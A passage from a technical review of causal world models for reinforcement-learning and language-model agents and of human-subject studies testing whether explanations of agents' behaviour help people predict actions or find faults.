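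The 2025 survey includes an offline method of this kind, PACE, which adjusts its estimates with a proxy. da Costa Cunha and colleagues report that it earned 65% more reward under confounding, but they designed both the method and the benchmark environments. Another of their algorithms infers the hidden confounder from the agent's trajectory, and they report that it closed 101% of the gap between a standard agent and an "oracle". The figure above 100% presumably reflects chance variation between runs, so both percentages are best treated as approximate.

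### Building a causal world model

Adjustment answers a question about one action and one outcome. To plan several steps ahead, an agent needs to know how all the relevant variables affect one another. It can learn this in four steps:

1. Factor the state into variables. For the coffee robot, these might include its speed, its motor temperature and its battery charge.
2. Find the causes of each variable. The agent can test whether the current speed improves its prediction of the next temperature once it already knows the other variables. It can also set the speed at random and record what changes afterwards.
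3. Fit an equation for each variable, using only its causes as inputs.
4. Plan by simulation. For each candidate action, replace the equations of the variables that the action sets, and run all the equations forward.

Suppose the learned equation for the motor is

next temperature = 0.8 × temperature + 20 × speed

The motor is at 50 degrees, the speed is 0.5, and the temperature must stay below 65. The robot considers raising its speed to 1.5 for one step. At the next step the speed would be 1.5, but the temperature would still be 0.8 × 50 + 20 × 0.5 = 50. One step later the temperature would be 0.8 × 50 + 20 × 1.5 = 70, so the robot rejects the action. It would not have detected this violation by predicting only one step ahead. A speed of 1.0 would give a temperature of 60, which is acceptable.

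With ten variables there are 100 possible arrows from one time step to the next, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ possible graphs. The agent can look for each variable's causes separately instead of comparing all the graphs. Madapathi combines the second and third steps. Training starts with every arrow present and adds a small penalty for each one that remains, so an arrow is kept only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh its penalty.

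An ordinary world model instead uses one network that takes the whole state and the action and predicts the whole next state. It can be just as accurate on familiar actions, but separate equations should be more accurate when the agent combines actions in new ways. If the robot has learned how speed affects temperature and how a heavy load affects the battery, it can use both equations to predict the result of changing speed and load together, even if it has never done so.

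### Does the causal structure help?

To test this, Madapathi generated seven artificial systems with 10 or 20 variables. Every model trained on 10,000 steps, and in half of those steps a random action set one variable. A planner then chose among six actions, using a model to reject any that would push a "safety" variable past its limit within three steps. In a quarter of the episodes no action was safe, and the planner was supposed to do nothing.

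The table shows the excess rate of safety violations, scaled so that 0 is the rate of a planner that simulates the true equations and 1 is the rate of a planner that expects actions to have no effect. For example, if these planners broke the limit in 10% and 30% of cases, a score of 0.25 would mean violations in 15% of cases. The ordinary model is the best of the three in seven of its eight entries.

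| Model | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set | 20 variables, one set | 20 variables, two set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, learned graph | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Causal, true graph | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Separate equations, no penalty on arrows | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary, told which variables actions set | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
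| Causal, with learned variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The causal model did better than the ordinary models on larger systems and on pairs of actions that never occurred in training, as expected from the theory. It also needed less data. On three of the smaller systems, it predicted more accurately after 2,000 steps than any ordinary model did after 10,000. On the smaller systems with familiar actions, however, its lead over the best ordinary model was within the noise. Much of the ordinary models' disadvantage also disappeared when the planner overwrote the variables that an action sets, which doesn't require a causal graph.

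The last row shows why the choice of variables matters. This model received the same observations but learned its own internal variables. An action on the third observed variable changed the third internal one, but training did not ensure that the two corresponded, so the model's interventions changed the wrong variables.

These results replace those in an earlier version of the paper, where Madapathi claimed 36 times fewer violations than a Transformer. Madapathi withdrew that claim after finding that the old model had learned a graph with no arrows. The true graph had eight arrows, so the empty graph had eight errors, a count Madapathi had taken as a sign of a precise graph. The old task also required no knowledge of indirect effects.

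The causal model still has an advantage in the new tests, because the artificial systems have the same form as its equations and the agent observes all the variables, with some noise. *WhatIf* (2026) applies the approach to robot manipulation, where the causal graph can change with the action. For example, a block affects its neighbour only if the robot pushes them together. The method infers hidden physical properties and compares candidate actions under the same circumstances.

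### When data cannot settle the graph

In the motor example, the speed comes before the temperature, so the arrow clearly points from speed to temperature. Without that time order, very different graphs can fit the same records equally well.

In the barometer example from the first section, the pressure moves the needle. A different model could have the needle cause the pressure. It sets the needle to low on 32% of days, then makes the pressure low with a probability of 89% if the needle is low and 2.2% if it is high. This model produces exactly the same records as the original, so no amount of extra data of the same kind could distinguish the two. A short experiment would distinguish them, because if somebody pushes the needle to low, the chance of low pressure stays at its usual 30% in the original model but rises to 89% in the new one.

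Data on additional variables can sometimes reveal which variables cause which. If A causes B and B causes C, then A and C are normally correlated, but the correlation disappears among cases with the same value of B. The same is true if the chain runs backwards or if B causes both A and C, so these correlations can't distinguish the three graphs. If A and C both cause B, then A and C are unrelated overall but become correlated among cases with the same value of B. An algorithm can recognise this last graph from records alone, provided there is no hidden common cause and no effects happen to cancel out.

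An expert can supply causal knowledge that the data doesn't determine. Anyone who knows how a barometer works can rule out an arrow from the needle to the weather. An engineer who built a machine can list the variables that each control sets, and this information helped the ordinary models in Madapathi's test. Giving the causal model the whole graph reduced its excess violations from 0.41 to 0.34 in the larger systems, where it had missed two to four of about 60 arrows. It made little difference in the smaller systems, where the model had already found every arrow.

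But even with the true graph, the planner was far from perfect, because it still had to learn the equations from noisy data. And if the expert rules out an arrow that exists, the program can't learn that effect however much data it collects. The best way to catch such a mistake is to compare predictions with the results of actual interventions.

### Must a robust agent have a causal model?

All these methods build a causal model deliberately. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, ask whether an agent could do without one and still cope with changes in its environment. They prove that, under certain conditions, it could not:

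- The agent makes a decision that does not change the environment, although its reward depends on both.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent is told which intervention somebody has made and chooses well after any intervention on a single variable, or any random mixture of such interventions.

Then its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its reward. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, except a few in which effects cancel exactly.

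The argument relies on the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent decides whether to close the shutters without seeing the weather. It loses 1 if it closes them and 2 if a storm comes while they are open, so it should close them if the chance of a storm is above 50%. An analyst who knows these losses but nothing about the weather tells the agent: "With probability p, somebody has set the pressure to low. Otherwise, somebody has prevented the storm." As p rises, the agent switches from open to closed at p = 0.625. If q is the chance of a storm at low pressure, then 0.625 × q = 0.5, so q = 0.8, which matches the storm's equation.

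The analyst can find the causal arrows in the same way. The agent switches at the same point whether the needle is pushed to low or to high, so the needle does not cause storms. If the agent is only nearly optimal, it may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the recovered probabilities slightly wrong. For small losses, this error grows in proportion to the loss, and the analyst may miss weak arrows.

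The Pong agents that followed their opponent's paddle are consistent with the theorem, because they failed when somebody froze the paddle and so did not meet its third condition. The theorem also implies that if the training data are not enough to tell whether the weather moves the needle or the reverse, no algorithm can learn from them to handle every intervention on either.

The first condition excludes ordinary RL, in which actions change the state. Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can be extended.

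### Agents that can pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a different result for environments that actions do change. Their agent observes the full state and receives a goal, such as "reach the coffee machine, then the office". The environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. For every goal with up to n stages, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

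This time the analyst gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose the robot skids one time in ten on a wet tile. The goal is to cross the tile 100 times and either press a left button first and skid at most k times, or press a right button first and skid more than k times. A good agent picks the more likely outcome. For k = 3 it presses the right button, and for k = 20 the left. It switches near k = 10, which reveals a skid probability of about 10%. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition model. The error for a transition with probability P is at most

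√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the skid, with n = 101 and a perfect agent, the bound is 0.042. If the agent is half as successful as the best possible one, the bound rises to 0.06. The bound falls as the goals get longer, so even an unreliable agent must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

An agent's choices reveal nothing useful when its goals concern only the next state, because it only has to pick the action most likely to succeed. It makes the same choice whether two actions succeed with probabilities of 90% and 20% or 60% and 50%.

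The theorem offers less reassurance about safety than its title might suggest. For an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the error bound at n = 101 is 0.0045, more than four times the probability, so an agent could meet the conditions and still have a model in which the event never happens. The theorem also requires that every state be reachable from every other, which excludes irreversible accidents such as a robot destroying itself in lava.

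Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, weakens the conditions with what are known as selection theorems. These derive an agent's internal structure from its performance. The agent may now act randomly and needs to do well only on average over a set of test goals. The key step treats each goal as a bet. If one side wins with probability 0.5 + m and the agent picks the wrong side with probability w, its relative loss is

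δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

If the better side wins 80% of the time, m is 0.3 and the loss is 0.75w, so an agent that loses only 3% picks the wrong side 4% of the time. If the better side wins 51% of the time, an agent with the same loss picks the wrong side 76% of the time, so nearly even bets are a weak test of what the agent has learned.

Nayebi also covers agents that can't observe the full state. Suppose two doors look identical to the coffee robot, but it could work out from its route that the office is behind the first with 80% probability and behind the second with 20%. If its memory doesn't distinguish the two routes, it must lose some bets that a better agent would win. An agent therefore needs a memory that distinguishes such routes to keep its losses low. Bets at even odds show only whether a probability is above or below 50%. To find the probability itself, the analyst must also offer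 the agent lotteries with known odds and see which it prefers to the bet.

In fully observed environments, these bets reveal the effects of the agent's actions, provided that choosing an action counts as an intervention. They do not generally reveal counterfactuals, which even a complete set of experiments can leave undetermined, as in the example of yesterday's storm in the first section. They also may not show which parts of a single state cause which others. This result therefore recovers less causal detail than the 2024 theorem, which gives the whole graph of the relevant variables but requires the agent to cope with interventions on all of them.

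### Why recoverable does not mean readable

The theorems prove that a model can be reconstructed from a capable agent's choices. They do not show that any part of the network stores this model separately, where an engineer could inspect it, or that the agent uses it to plan.

Reconstructing the model could also require a very large number of test goals. In the 2025 method, this number grows with the number of actions, the square of the number of states, and n. For a grid of 108 cells with four actions and n = 100, that is about 4.7 million goals. The result would be a table of 46,656 probabilities whose rows and columns are states rather than named concepts such as "wet floor", so someone would still have to turn it into something people can read.

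An agent may not act on information that a probe can decode, so probing the network directly would not answer the question. In a simple grid world described in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a language model's actions were not always consistent with the information in its activations. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose it anyway.

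### Causal models in language-model agents

Language-model agents often work with several connected tools, and an action in one can have delayed effects in another. For example, changing a payment may affect a shipment. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027), a conference paper released in October 2026, tests whether a causal graph of such effects improves an agent's decisions.

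The CausalCompose system records which changes in one tool follow actions in another and checks whether the pattern repeats. When the language model proposes an action, the system checks the action's prerequisites, predicts its effects and returns it for revision if there is a problem. After the action, the system compares the prediction with what happened.

Song and Cai prove that the system becomes very likely to find every real arrow as it collects more evidence. If each trial has a 30% chance of detecting a given effect, the chance that ten independent trials all miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. But the proof doesn't cover false arrows, and the system accepts an arrow after a single detection. If coincidences produced a false detection in 5% of trials, the system would have a 64% chance of accepting a nonexistent arrow after 20 trials.

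They compared CausalCompose with several controls. One agent had no world model, one predicted from recorded sequences, one used correlations, and one received the true causal graph. The tests were household tasks in the text-based environment ALFWorld and customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The table gives the success rates:

| Agent | Household | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
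| No world model | 41.8% | 38.1% | 18.2% |
| Sequence model | 37.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Correlation model | 35.1% | 43.9% | 21.9% |
| True causal graph | 42.5% | 52.4% | 23.8% |
| CausalCompose | 49.6% | 54.9% | 39.1% |

CausalCompose had the highest success rate in every column. But in the airline tasks, the agent did worse with the true causal graph than with the sequence model, and in the 134 household tasks, the true graph helped it solve just one more task than it solved with no world model (57 instead of 56). All five non-causal world models in the household test, including three not shown here, did worse than no world model, so extra predictions can evidently distract an agent as well as help it.

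Song and Cai give no confidence intervals for these success rates and describe such results as diagnostic comparisons, not precise rankings. For two independent runs of 134 tasks, the 95% margin on the difference would be about 12 points. CausalCompose's lead over using no world model in the household tasks was less than 8 points.

In one set of customer-service tests, highlighting the current goal without changing the graphs raised the success rate from 45% to 75% for agents with the true graph and from 45% to 60% for agents with a learned graph. The published comparisons do not include a sequence model with the same highlighting and action checks, so it is unclear how much of CausalCompose's advantage comes from causal knowledge.

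The comparison is cleaner in an artificial system with known equations. Without a confounder, the sequence model's squared error was 0.043, almost the same as the 0.040 of a causal model with the true graph. With strong confounding, the sequence model's error rose to 16.3, while the causal model's stayed at about 0.040. The causal model's advantage shrank by about half when the observed action gave more information about the hidden cause. These results support the theory, but they don't measure how much confounding occurs in ordinary tool use, where the agent usually chooses its own actions.

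Language models can also serve as world models themselves, with mixed results. *ScratchWorld* (2026) tested whether seven models could detect when one event had triggered another. This had happened in half the cases, but the models reported it in only 1.4% of them and never reconstructed a complete causal chain correctly.

In *CivWorldBench* (2026), language models advised an agent in a strategy game. Kimi scored higher than Opus and Sol at forecasting from associations, but the researchers estimated that Opus and Sol improved the agent's decisions more. In one game, the agent mistook a conditional risk of losing cities for a certainty. Opus corrected the mistake and recommended spending the remaining gold on a single fortified defender, which saved two cities. Sol once recommended raising taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came, and the tax increase slowed the agent's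 research.

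## Causal explanations and whether explanations help people

A causal model can also help people understand why an agent acts as it does. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, built one for an agent that plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases, train soldiers and attack each other. A user watching the agent can ask "why did it do that?" or "why didn't it do this instead?", and a program uses the causal model to answer.

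### Why a supply depot and not barracks?

Madumal and colleagues call their model an action influence model. In an ordinary structural causal model, each variable has one equation. Here it has a separate equation for each action that affects it, so every arrow in the causal graph carries the name of an action. Their simplified version of the game has nine variables and four actions. The arrows include:

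- "build supply depot", from the number of workers to the number of depots
- "train marine", from the numbers of depots and barracks to the size of the agent's army
- "attack", from the size of the army to the enemy units and buildings destroyed, which earn the reward.

A person draws the arrows. While the agent trains, the program learns the equations by fitting regressions to stored records of the state before and after each action. A record of the agent building a depot updates only the equation for depots.

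Suppose the agent has 12 workers, one depot, two barracks and an army of 22. It builds a second depot, and the user asks why it didn't build barracks. The program works out an answer as follows:

1. It follows the arrows from the agent's action to the reward: depots → army → enemy units and buildings destroyed.
2. It does the same for the action the user asked about: barracks → army → enemy units and buildings destroyed.
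3. It estimates a state in which building barracks would have been the right choice. This state has three depots, and everything else is the same.
4. It keeps only what differs between the two cases, which is one depot against three.
5. It fills in a template. The answer is roughly that a depot is better because the agent needs more depots, and that the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

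Answering a "why" question requires only the first step. If the chain is long, the program reports only the action's immediate effect, the variables that lead directly to the reward, and the reward.

The researchers describe three as the optimal number of depots at that moment, but it is unclear from their formal definition how the program gets this number. The template also omits the number, so the user doesn't learn that, according to the model, the agent would switch to building barracks once it had three depots.

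### What 120 people learned from the answers

To test the explanations, Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and divided them into four equal groups. One group only watched videos of the agent. Another also received explanations, generated by an earlier method, that an action was likely to increase some relevant variable. The other two groups received causal explanations, one in the form described above and the other in a form that broke the actions down further.

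Each session took about 40 minutes. Participants first learned to recognise the agent's actions. They then watched five 15-second clips, and those in the groups with explanations could ask as many "why" and "why not" questions as they liked. After each clip, they rated the explanations on a five-point scale. Next, participants watched eight new clips and had to predict the agent's next action in each. Four of these tasks could be solved with a causal chain from the earlier clips, and the other four required combining several chains. At the end, participants rated their trust in the agent.

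A correct prediction earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1, so the maximum was 16 and someone who always answered "I don't know" would get 8.

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Causal explanations | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal explanations | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| Video only | 8.53 |

People given the simpler causal explanations predicted actions significantly better than those given relevant-variable explanations or only video. On average, they predicted about five and a half of the eight actions correctly, compared with just over four in the video-only group. The detailed causal explanations were not significantly better than the relevant-variable explanations or video alone, so adding detail to a causal graph does not necessarily make it more useful.

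Participants also rated the causal explanations significantly higher than the relevant-variable explanations for completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction, by 0.7 to 1.0 points. Compared with video alone, only the rating for sufficient detail was significantly higher. Ratings for understanding did not differ significantly in either comparison, even though the causal group had predicted the agent's actions better.

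None of the four trust ratings (confidence, predictability, reliability and safety) improved significantly. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent before they trust it, or that the agent may not be a trustworthy player. If the second reason is right, the result is not a failure, because an explanation that made people trust a bad player would be harmful.

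### Explanations that look ahead

The same researchers continued this work in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They first collected 240 explanations from 30 people, who described the behaviour of StarCraft agents in their own words. Participants most often mentioned the agent's actions and features of the game, followed by what the agent would do later. One wrote, for instance, that the agent would want barracks so that it could train soldiers. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. However, the participants had just predicted the agent's next action on the same page, which may have led them to think about the future more than they otherwise would.

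The paper also points out a weakness of action influence models. Their equations describe the game, not the policy, so they can show that an action was sensible without revealing the agent's reason for it. In Pong, for example, a correct causal graph of the game would produce the explanation that the agent moved up to return the ball, even if the agent was following its opponent's paddle.

The new method therefore trains a small decision tree to imitate the agent. To keep the explanations short, the tree has as many leaves as there are actions, so the StarCraft agent's tree has four. The table shows how often each kind of model correctly predicted the agent's next action, using the most accurate type of equation for each task.

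| Task | Equations | Small decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |
| Cart-pole | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| Lunar lander | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| Mountain car | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Two-legged robot | 56.9% | 68.0% |

The tree was more accurate in every task. But in the lunar lander it still predicted the wrong action more than a quarter of the time, and an explanation based on a wrong prediction doesn't describe what the agent did.

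The tree is also used to answer "why not" questions. Suppose an agent with three barracks builds a supply depot, the user asks why it did not build barracks, and the tree contains the test "more than two barracks". The program changes the number of barracks to 1.99, just below the threshold, and the tree's output becomes "build barracks", so the explanation is that the agent already has three. The program includes a variable in the explanation only if it also lies on the causal chain of the action the user asked about, which excludes variables that the tree tests but that are unrelated to that action.

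Finally, a recurrent neural network predicts which later action the current one makes possible. If the agent trains a marine, the explanation might be that its army is smaller than the optimal 18 and that another marine will enable it to attack.

The researchers tested these explanations on 90 people in three scenarios. In one, the agent attacked an enemy base, and in another it rescued a missing unit. In the third, the agent and the participant built something together, and the participant chose their own next action instead of predicting the agent's. Everyone saw all three scenarios, each with a different kind of explanation. Each percentage in the table is based on 30 people who answered four questions each.

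| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Joint building task | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly better than causal ones only in the joint task. The ratings followed a similar pattern. In the joint task, 42% of ratings for distal explanations were the top score for understanding, compared with 19% for causal ones. Distal explanations may have done better in this task partly because they name the action the agent is preparing for, which is a strong hint about what the participant should do next.

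The earlier result for causal explanations held up only in part. The explanations were significantly better than no explanation only in the attack scenario, and only in a test that treats a person's four answers as independent. A test comparing participants' scores narrowly missed significance at the usual 5% level.

### Learning the graph instead of drawing it

Both methods need a person to draw the causal graph, which becomes impractical in large environments. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) learn the graph from the agent's experience. Their program keeps an arrow from one variable to another if the first still helps to predict the second when all the other variables are known. Their program also works with continuous actions, which action influence models can't handle accurately.

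This produces one graph for all actions, but an explanation should contain only what matters for the action in question. For example, the number of barracks affects the next number of marines if the agent trains a marine, but not if it builds a depot. The model therefore learns an action-dependent weight for each cause, and the program leaves out causes whose weight is below a threshold. To explain an action, the program simulates the next few steps, connects the variables from one step to the next and keeps the paths that lead from the action to a reward.

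In a StarCraft task with a reward for each new marine, the program recovered several rules of the game. The agent needs a depot before it can build barracks, barracks produce marines, and the number of depots limits the number of marines. So the explanation for building a depot was that it lets the agent build barracks and raises the limit on marines.

But the graph had no arrow from workers to money, although in the real game more workers bring in more money. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the agent not having tried building extra workers often enough during exploration to reveal the effect. Someone who knows the game could use the missing arrow to find a gap in the agent's training, but anyone else might conclude that workers don't affect income.

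The researchers also built an artificial environment with misleading correlations and a known graph. Their method identified 99.3% of the dependencies correctly, compared with 97.0% when learning a separate graph for each action and 90.0% when using the weights alone, without first removing arrows. In StarCraft, using the weights alone led to explanations such as the number of depots growing naturally with time.

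In the marine task, the agent learned its policy using the same world model that the researchers later used to explain its actions, and it learned about as well as agents with ordinary world models. Sharing the model connects the explanation more closely to the agent than fitting a model afterwards would, but the policy is still a separate network and may not use the causes in the graph. The method also requires the variables to be specified in advance. The game's interface supplies hundreds, which the researchers reduced to six. They measured accuracy and reward but did not test whether the explanations helped people.

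### Measuring what people can do

Many researchers evaluate explanations by asking people how well they understood them. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that this reveals people's opinions but not whether the explanations work. The answers can also depend on how the questions are worded and who takes part. They propose measuring whether an explanation changes what people can do. The two main purposes they distinguish are helping developers find faults in an agent and helping people who work alongside an agent coordinate with it.

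| Task for participants | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predict the agent's next action | Reveals little about long-term plans and can be easy to guess |
| Pick the agent's overall goal from a list | Requires several agents trained with different rewards |
| Predict the agent's next sub-goal | Researchers don't agree on what a sub-goal is |
| Find a change in the state that would change the agent's action | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |
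| Complete a task together with the agent | A team can succeed without any explanation |

They also suggest recording how long people take, although times vary a lot for other reasons. The choice of task limits which explanations researchers can test. If people have to predict the next action, the explanation can't mention it. If they have to name a changed state that would lead to a different action, a counterfactual explanation gives away the answer.

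Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that receives no explanation, because people may do well by guessing or using common sense. In the StarCraft rescue scenario, participants without an explanation were right 62% of the time. Gyevnar and Towers still see a use for ratings. If people feel confident after reading an explanation but make wrong predictions, the explanation may have done more harm than good, and researchers can detect this only by recording both ratings and predictions.

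### Guessing an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) put one of these proposals into practice in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. One learned to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, and one to survive. The fourth learned to lose a life as quickly as possible, which tests whether people can recognise behaviour that makes no sense to a human player.

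They recruited 100 people through Prolific, another online platform. Each person saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions about each kind. Participants picked the agent's goal from the four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They also rated their confidence in each answer and, later, how well each kind of explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal.

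| Explanation | Correct answers | Understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from the agent's training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Heat map of the parts of the screen that influence the action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Only the video was clearly better than chance for every goal, with accuracy ranging from about 40% for eating dots to 69% for eating energy pills and ghosts. The reward forecast beat chance overall, but it was close to useless for the three goals other than losing a life. The agent with that goal was the only one with negative rewards, so participants could recognise it from the minus signs.

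People given the remaining two explanations did not do measurably better than guessing. With the heat maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. The parts of the screen that people thought mattered for a given goal evidently differed from the parts the networks used.

Participants thought they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, although they were right only about half as often. Their confidence in individual answers was also an unreliable guide to their accuracy. With the video, accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones, but with the description of the next action, only 21% of the 48 "very confident" answers were right. Towers and colleagues mention two earlier studies with similarly trained agents that also found high confidence and poor accuracy.

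The comparison between the methods is less reliable than the finding about confidence. The task was to identify a long-term goal, which favours the video and the forecast because the other two methods only explain the next action. Towers had also helped develop both of the better-performing methods. Some participants said the survey or the explanations were confusing, and the researchers say they would add attention checks if they repeated the study. None of the four methods used a causal graph or symbolic rules, so the results don't show how well such explanations would work.

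### Finding out why an agent failed

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025), participants had to find the cause of a fault. The agents made coffee in a grid world, using a fictional recipe that could include lava. The researchers trained each agent in a fixed layout, then changed part of it so that the agent failed.

The agents used DreamerV3, whose world model predicts forwards in time. Singh and colleagues added a second model that predicts backwards. If the user wanted the agent to take a different action, the first model predicts the state that action would have led to. From that state and action, the second model produces an image of the state that should have come before. If someone has moved an ingredient, for example, this image may show it in its old place.

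The researchers randomly assigned 70 people to two groups. All participants watched videos of four failures and saw four snapshots from each. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw, next to each snapshot, an image of what the agent had expected. Participants then described the cause of each failure by choosing one of four objects and one of four phrases about what had happened to it, so a random guess would be right one time in 16.

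| What the researchers changed | With explanations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved a necessary object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked access to a necessary object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a necessary object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The difference was statistically significant in every row. Participants who received explanations also reported higher satisfaction and lower mental workload, and took about the same time. This is the clearest evidence so far that an explanation can help people find a fault.

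However, the experiment made the task unusually easy to explain. The agents had seen only one layout, so the backward model was likely to reproduce it, and participants could often find the fault by comparing two pictures. For an agent trained in many layouts, the model might not produce such a clear picture. The method also doesn't check that the agent would take the desired action in the state shown. Singh and colleagues hope that users could correct an agent by changing its surroundings, but they did not test this.

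Participants' trust also rose significantly, although they had just watched the agents fail four times. Perhaps they appreciated seeing what had gone wrong. But higher trust in an agent that fails whenever somebody moves an object is not obviously a benefit, so it is hard to count these ratings in the method's favour.

### Explanations written by a language model

A language model can turn a technical explanation into ordinary prose, but it can also make things up. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, try to limit this by giving the model a path through a decision tree, which they distil from the agent's policy with DAgger. To explain an action, they list the tests on the path from the top of the tree to the leaf. The language model writes the explanation from this list, a description of the environment and a few examples.

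In one of their environments, an engineer clears rubble while a medic rescues victims. One engineer agent might move east to search unexplored rooms and another to reach some rubble, and the move alone doesn't show which. The language model can infer the agent's goal from its path, which consists largely of tests about whether rooms have been explored for the first agent and contains tests about rubble for the second.

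An expert checked explanations written by GPT-4 for 20 such ambiguous moves by the searching agent. The model identified the agent's strategy correctly in 90% of cases when given decision paths, and in none when given a sample of the agent's past states and actions instead. However, when an agent that prioritized clearing rubble was pursuing a short-term goal, the model predicted its next action correctly in 40% of cases with the path and 75% with the sample.

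Zhang and colleagues also ran a study with human participants. People predicted the agent's actions more accurately with these explanations, preferred them to those from the alternative methods and found them as helpful as explanations written by a human expert. The decision paths also led to significantly less invented content. The researchers observed that participants without specialist knowledge had trouble recognising invented facts, so a fluent explanation with a false reason can convince people and lead them to expect the wrong behaviour.

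Decision paths only partly solve the problem. They describe the tree, not the network, and they list tests without giving the agent's intention, so the language model has to infer it. An explanation can therefore repeat every test correctly and still give the wrong reason.

### Which symbolic and causal methods have faced such tests

Policy graphs are another symbolic method that researchers have tested on people. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) groups similar states together and labels each group with predicates supplied by the user. Arrows between the groups show the agent's actions and how likely each transition is. The graph also shows each group's estimated future reward and estimated risk of breaking a safety rule. The researchers compared these graphs with an earlier version without risk estimates, called CAPS, and with explanations of single decisions. Both kinds of graph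 helped people understand the policies better than explanations of single decisions did, and people were about equally accurate with either graph. The researchers also tested whether people could identify the safer of two agents, and report that the graphs with risk estimates were useful for this.

| Method | What people had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action influence models | Predict the next action | Better than no explanation in the first study, but in only one of three later scenarios |
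| Distal explanations | Predict the next action, or choose their own | Better than no explanation in all three scenarios |
| Decision paths with a language model | Predict the next action | Better predictions than with other methods |
| Policy graphs with risk estimates | Understand policies and identify the safer agent | Better than explanations of single decisions, similar to graphs without risk estimates |
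| Missing preconditions in the user's vocabulary | Solve a Sokoban puzzle | Faster than with heat maps |

All of these results come from games or simulations, and the researchers who developed each method also tested it. Most of the tests measure whether people can predict a single action or understand a simple rule, which is easier than finding a fault nobody has told them about.

Many methods meant to produce readable policies, including NUDGE, BlendRL and the decision tree that exposed the shortcut in Pong, have not had even this much testing. The studies of distilled programs relied on opinions or measured simulatability without human participants. Researchers could test explanations directly by training agents with known faults, such as following the opponent's paddle, and giving them to people who don't know about the faults. Some people would get the decision tree, some a causal explanation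 and some only videos. The researchers would then count how many people in each group found the fault and how many reported one that didn't exist.
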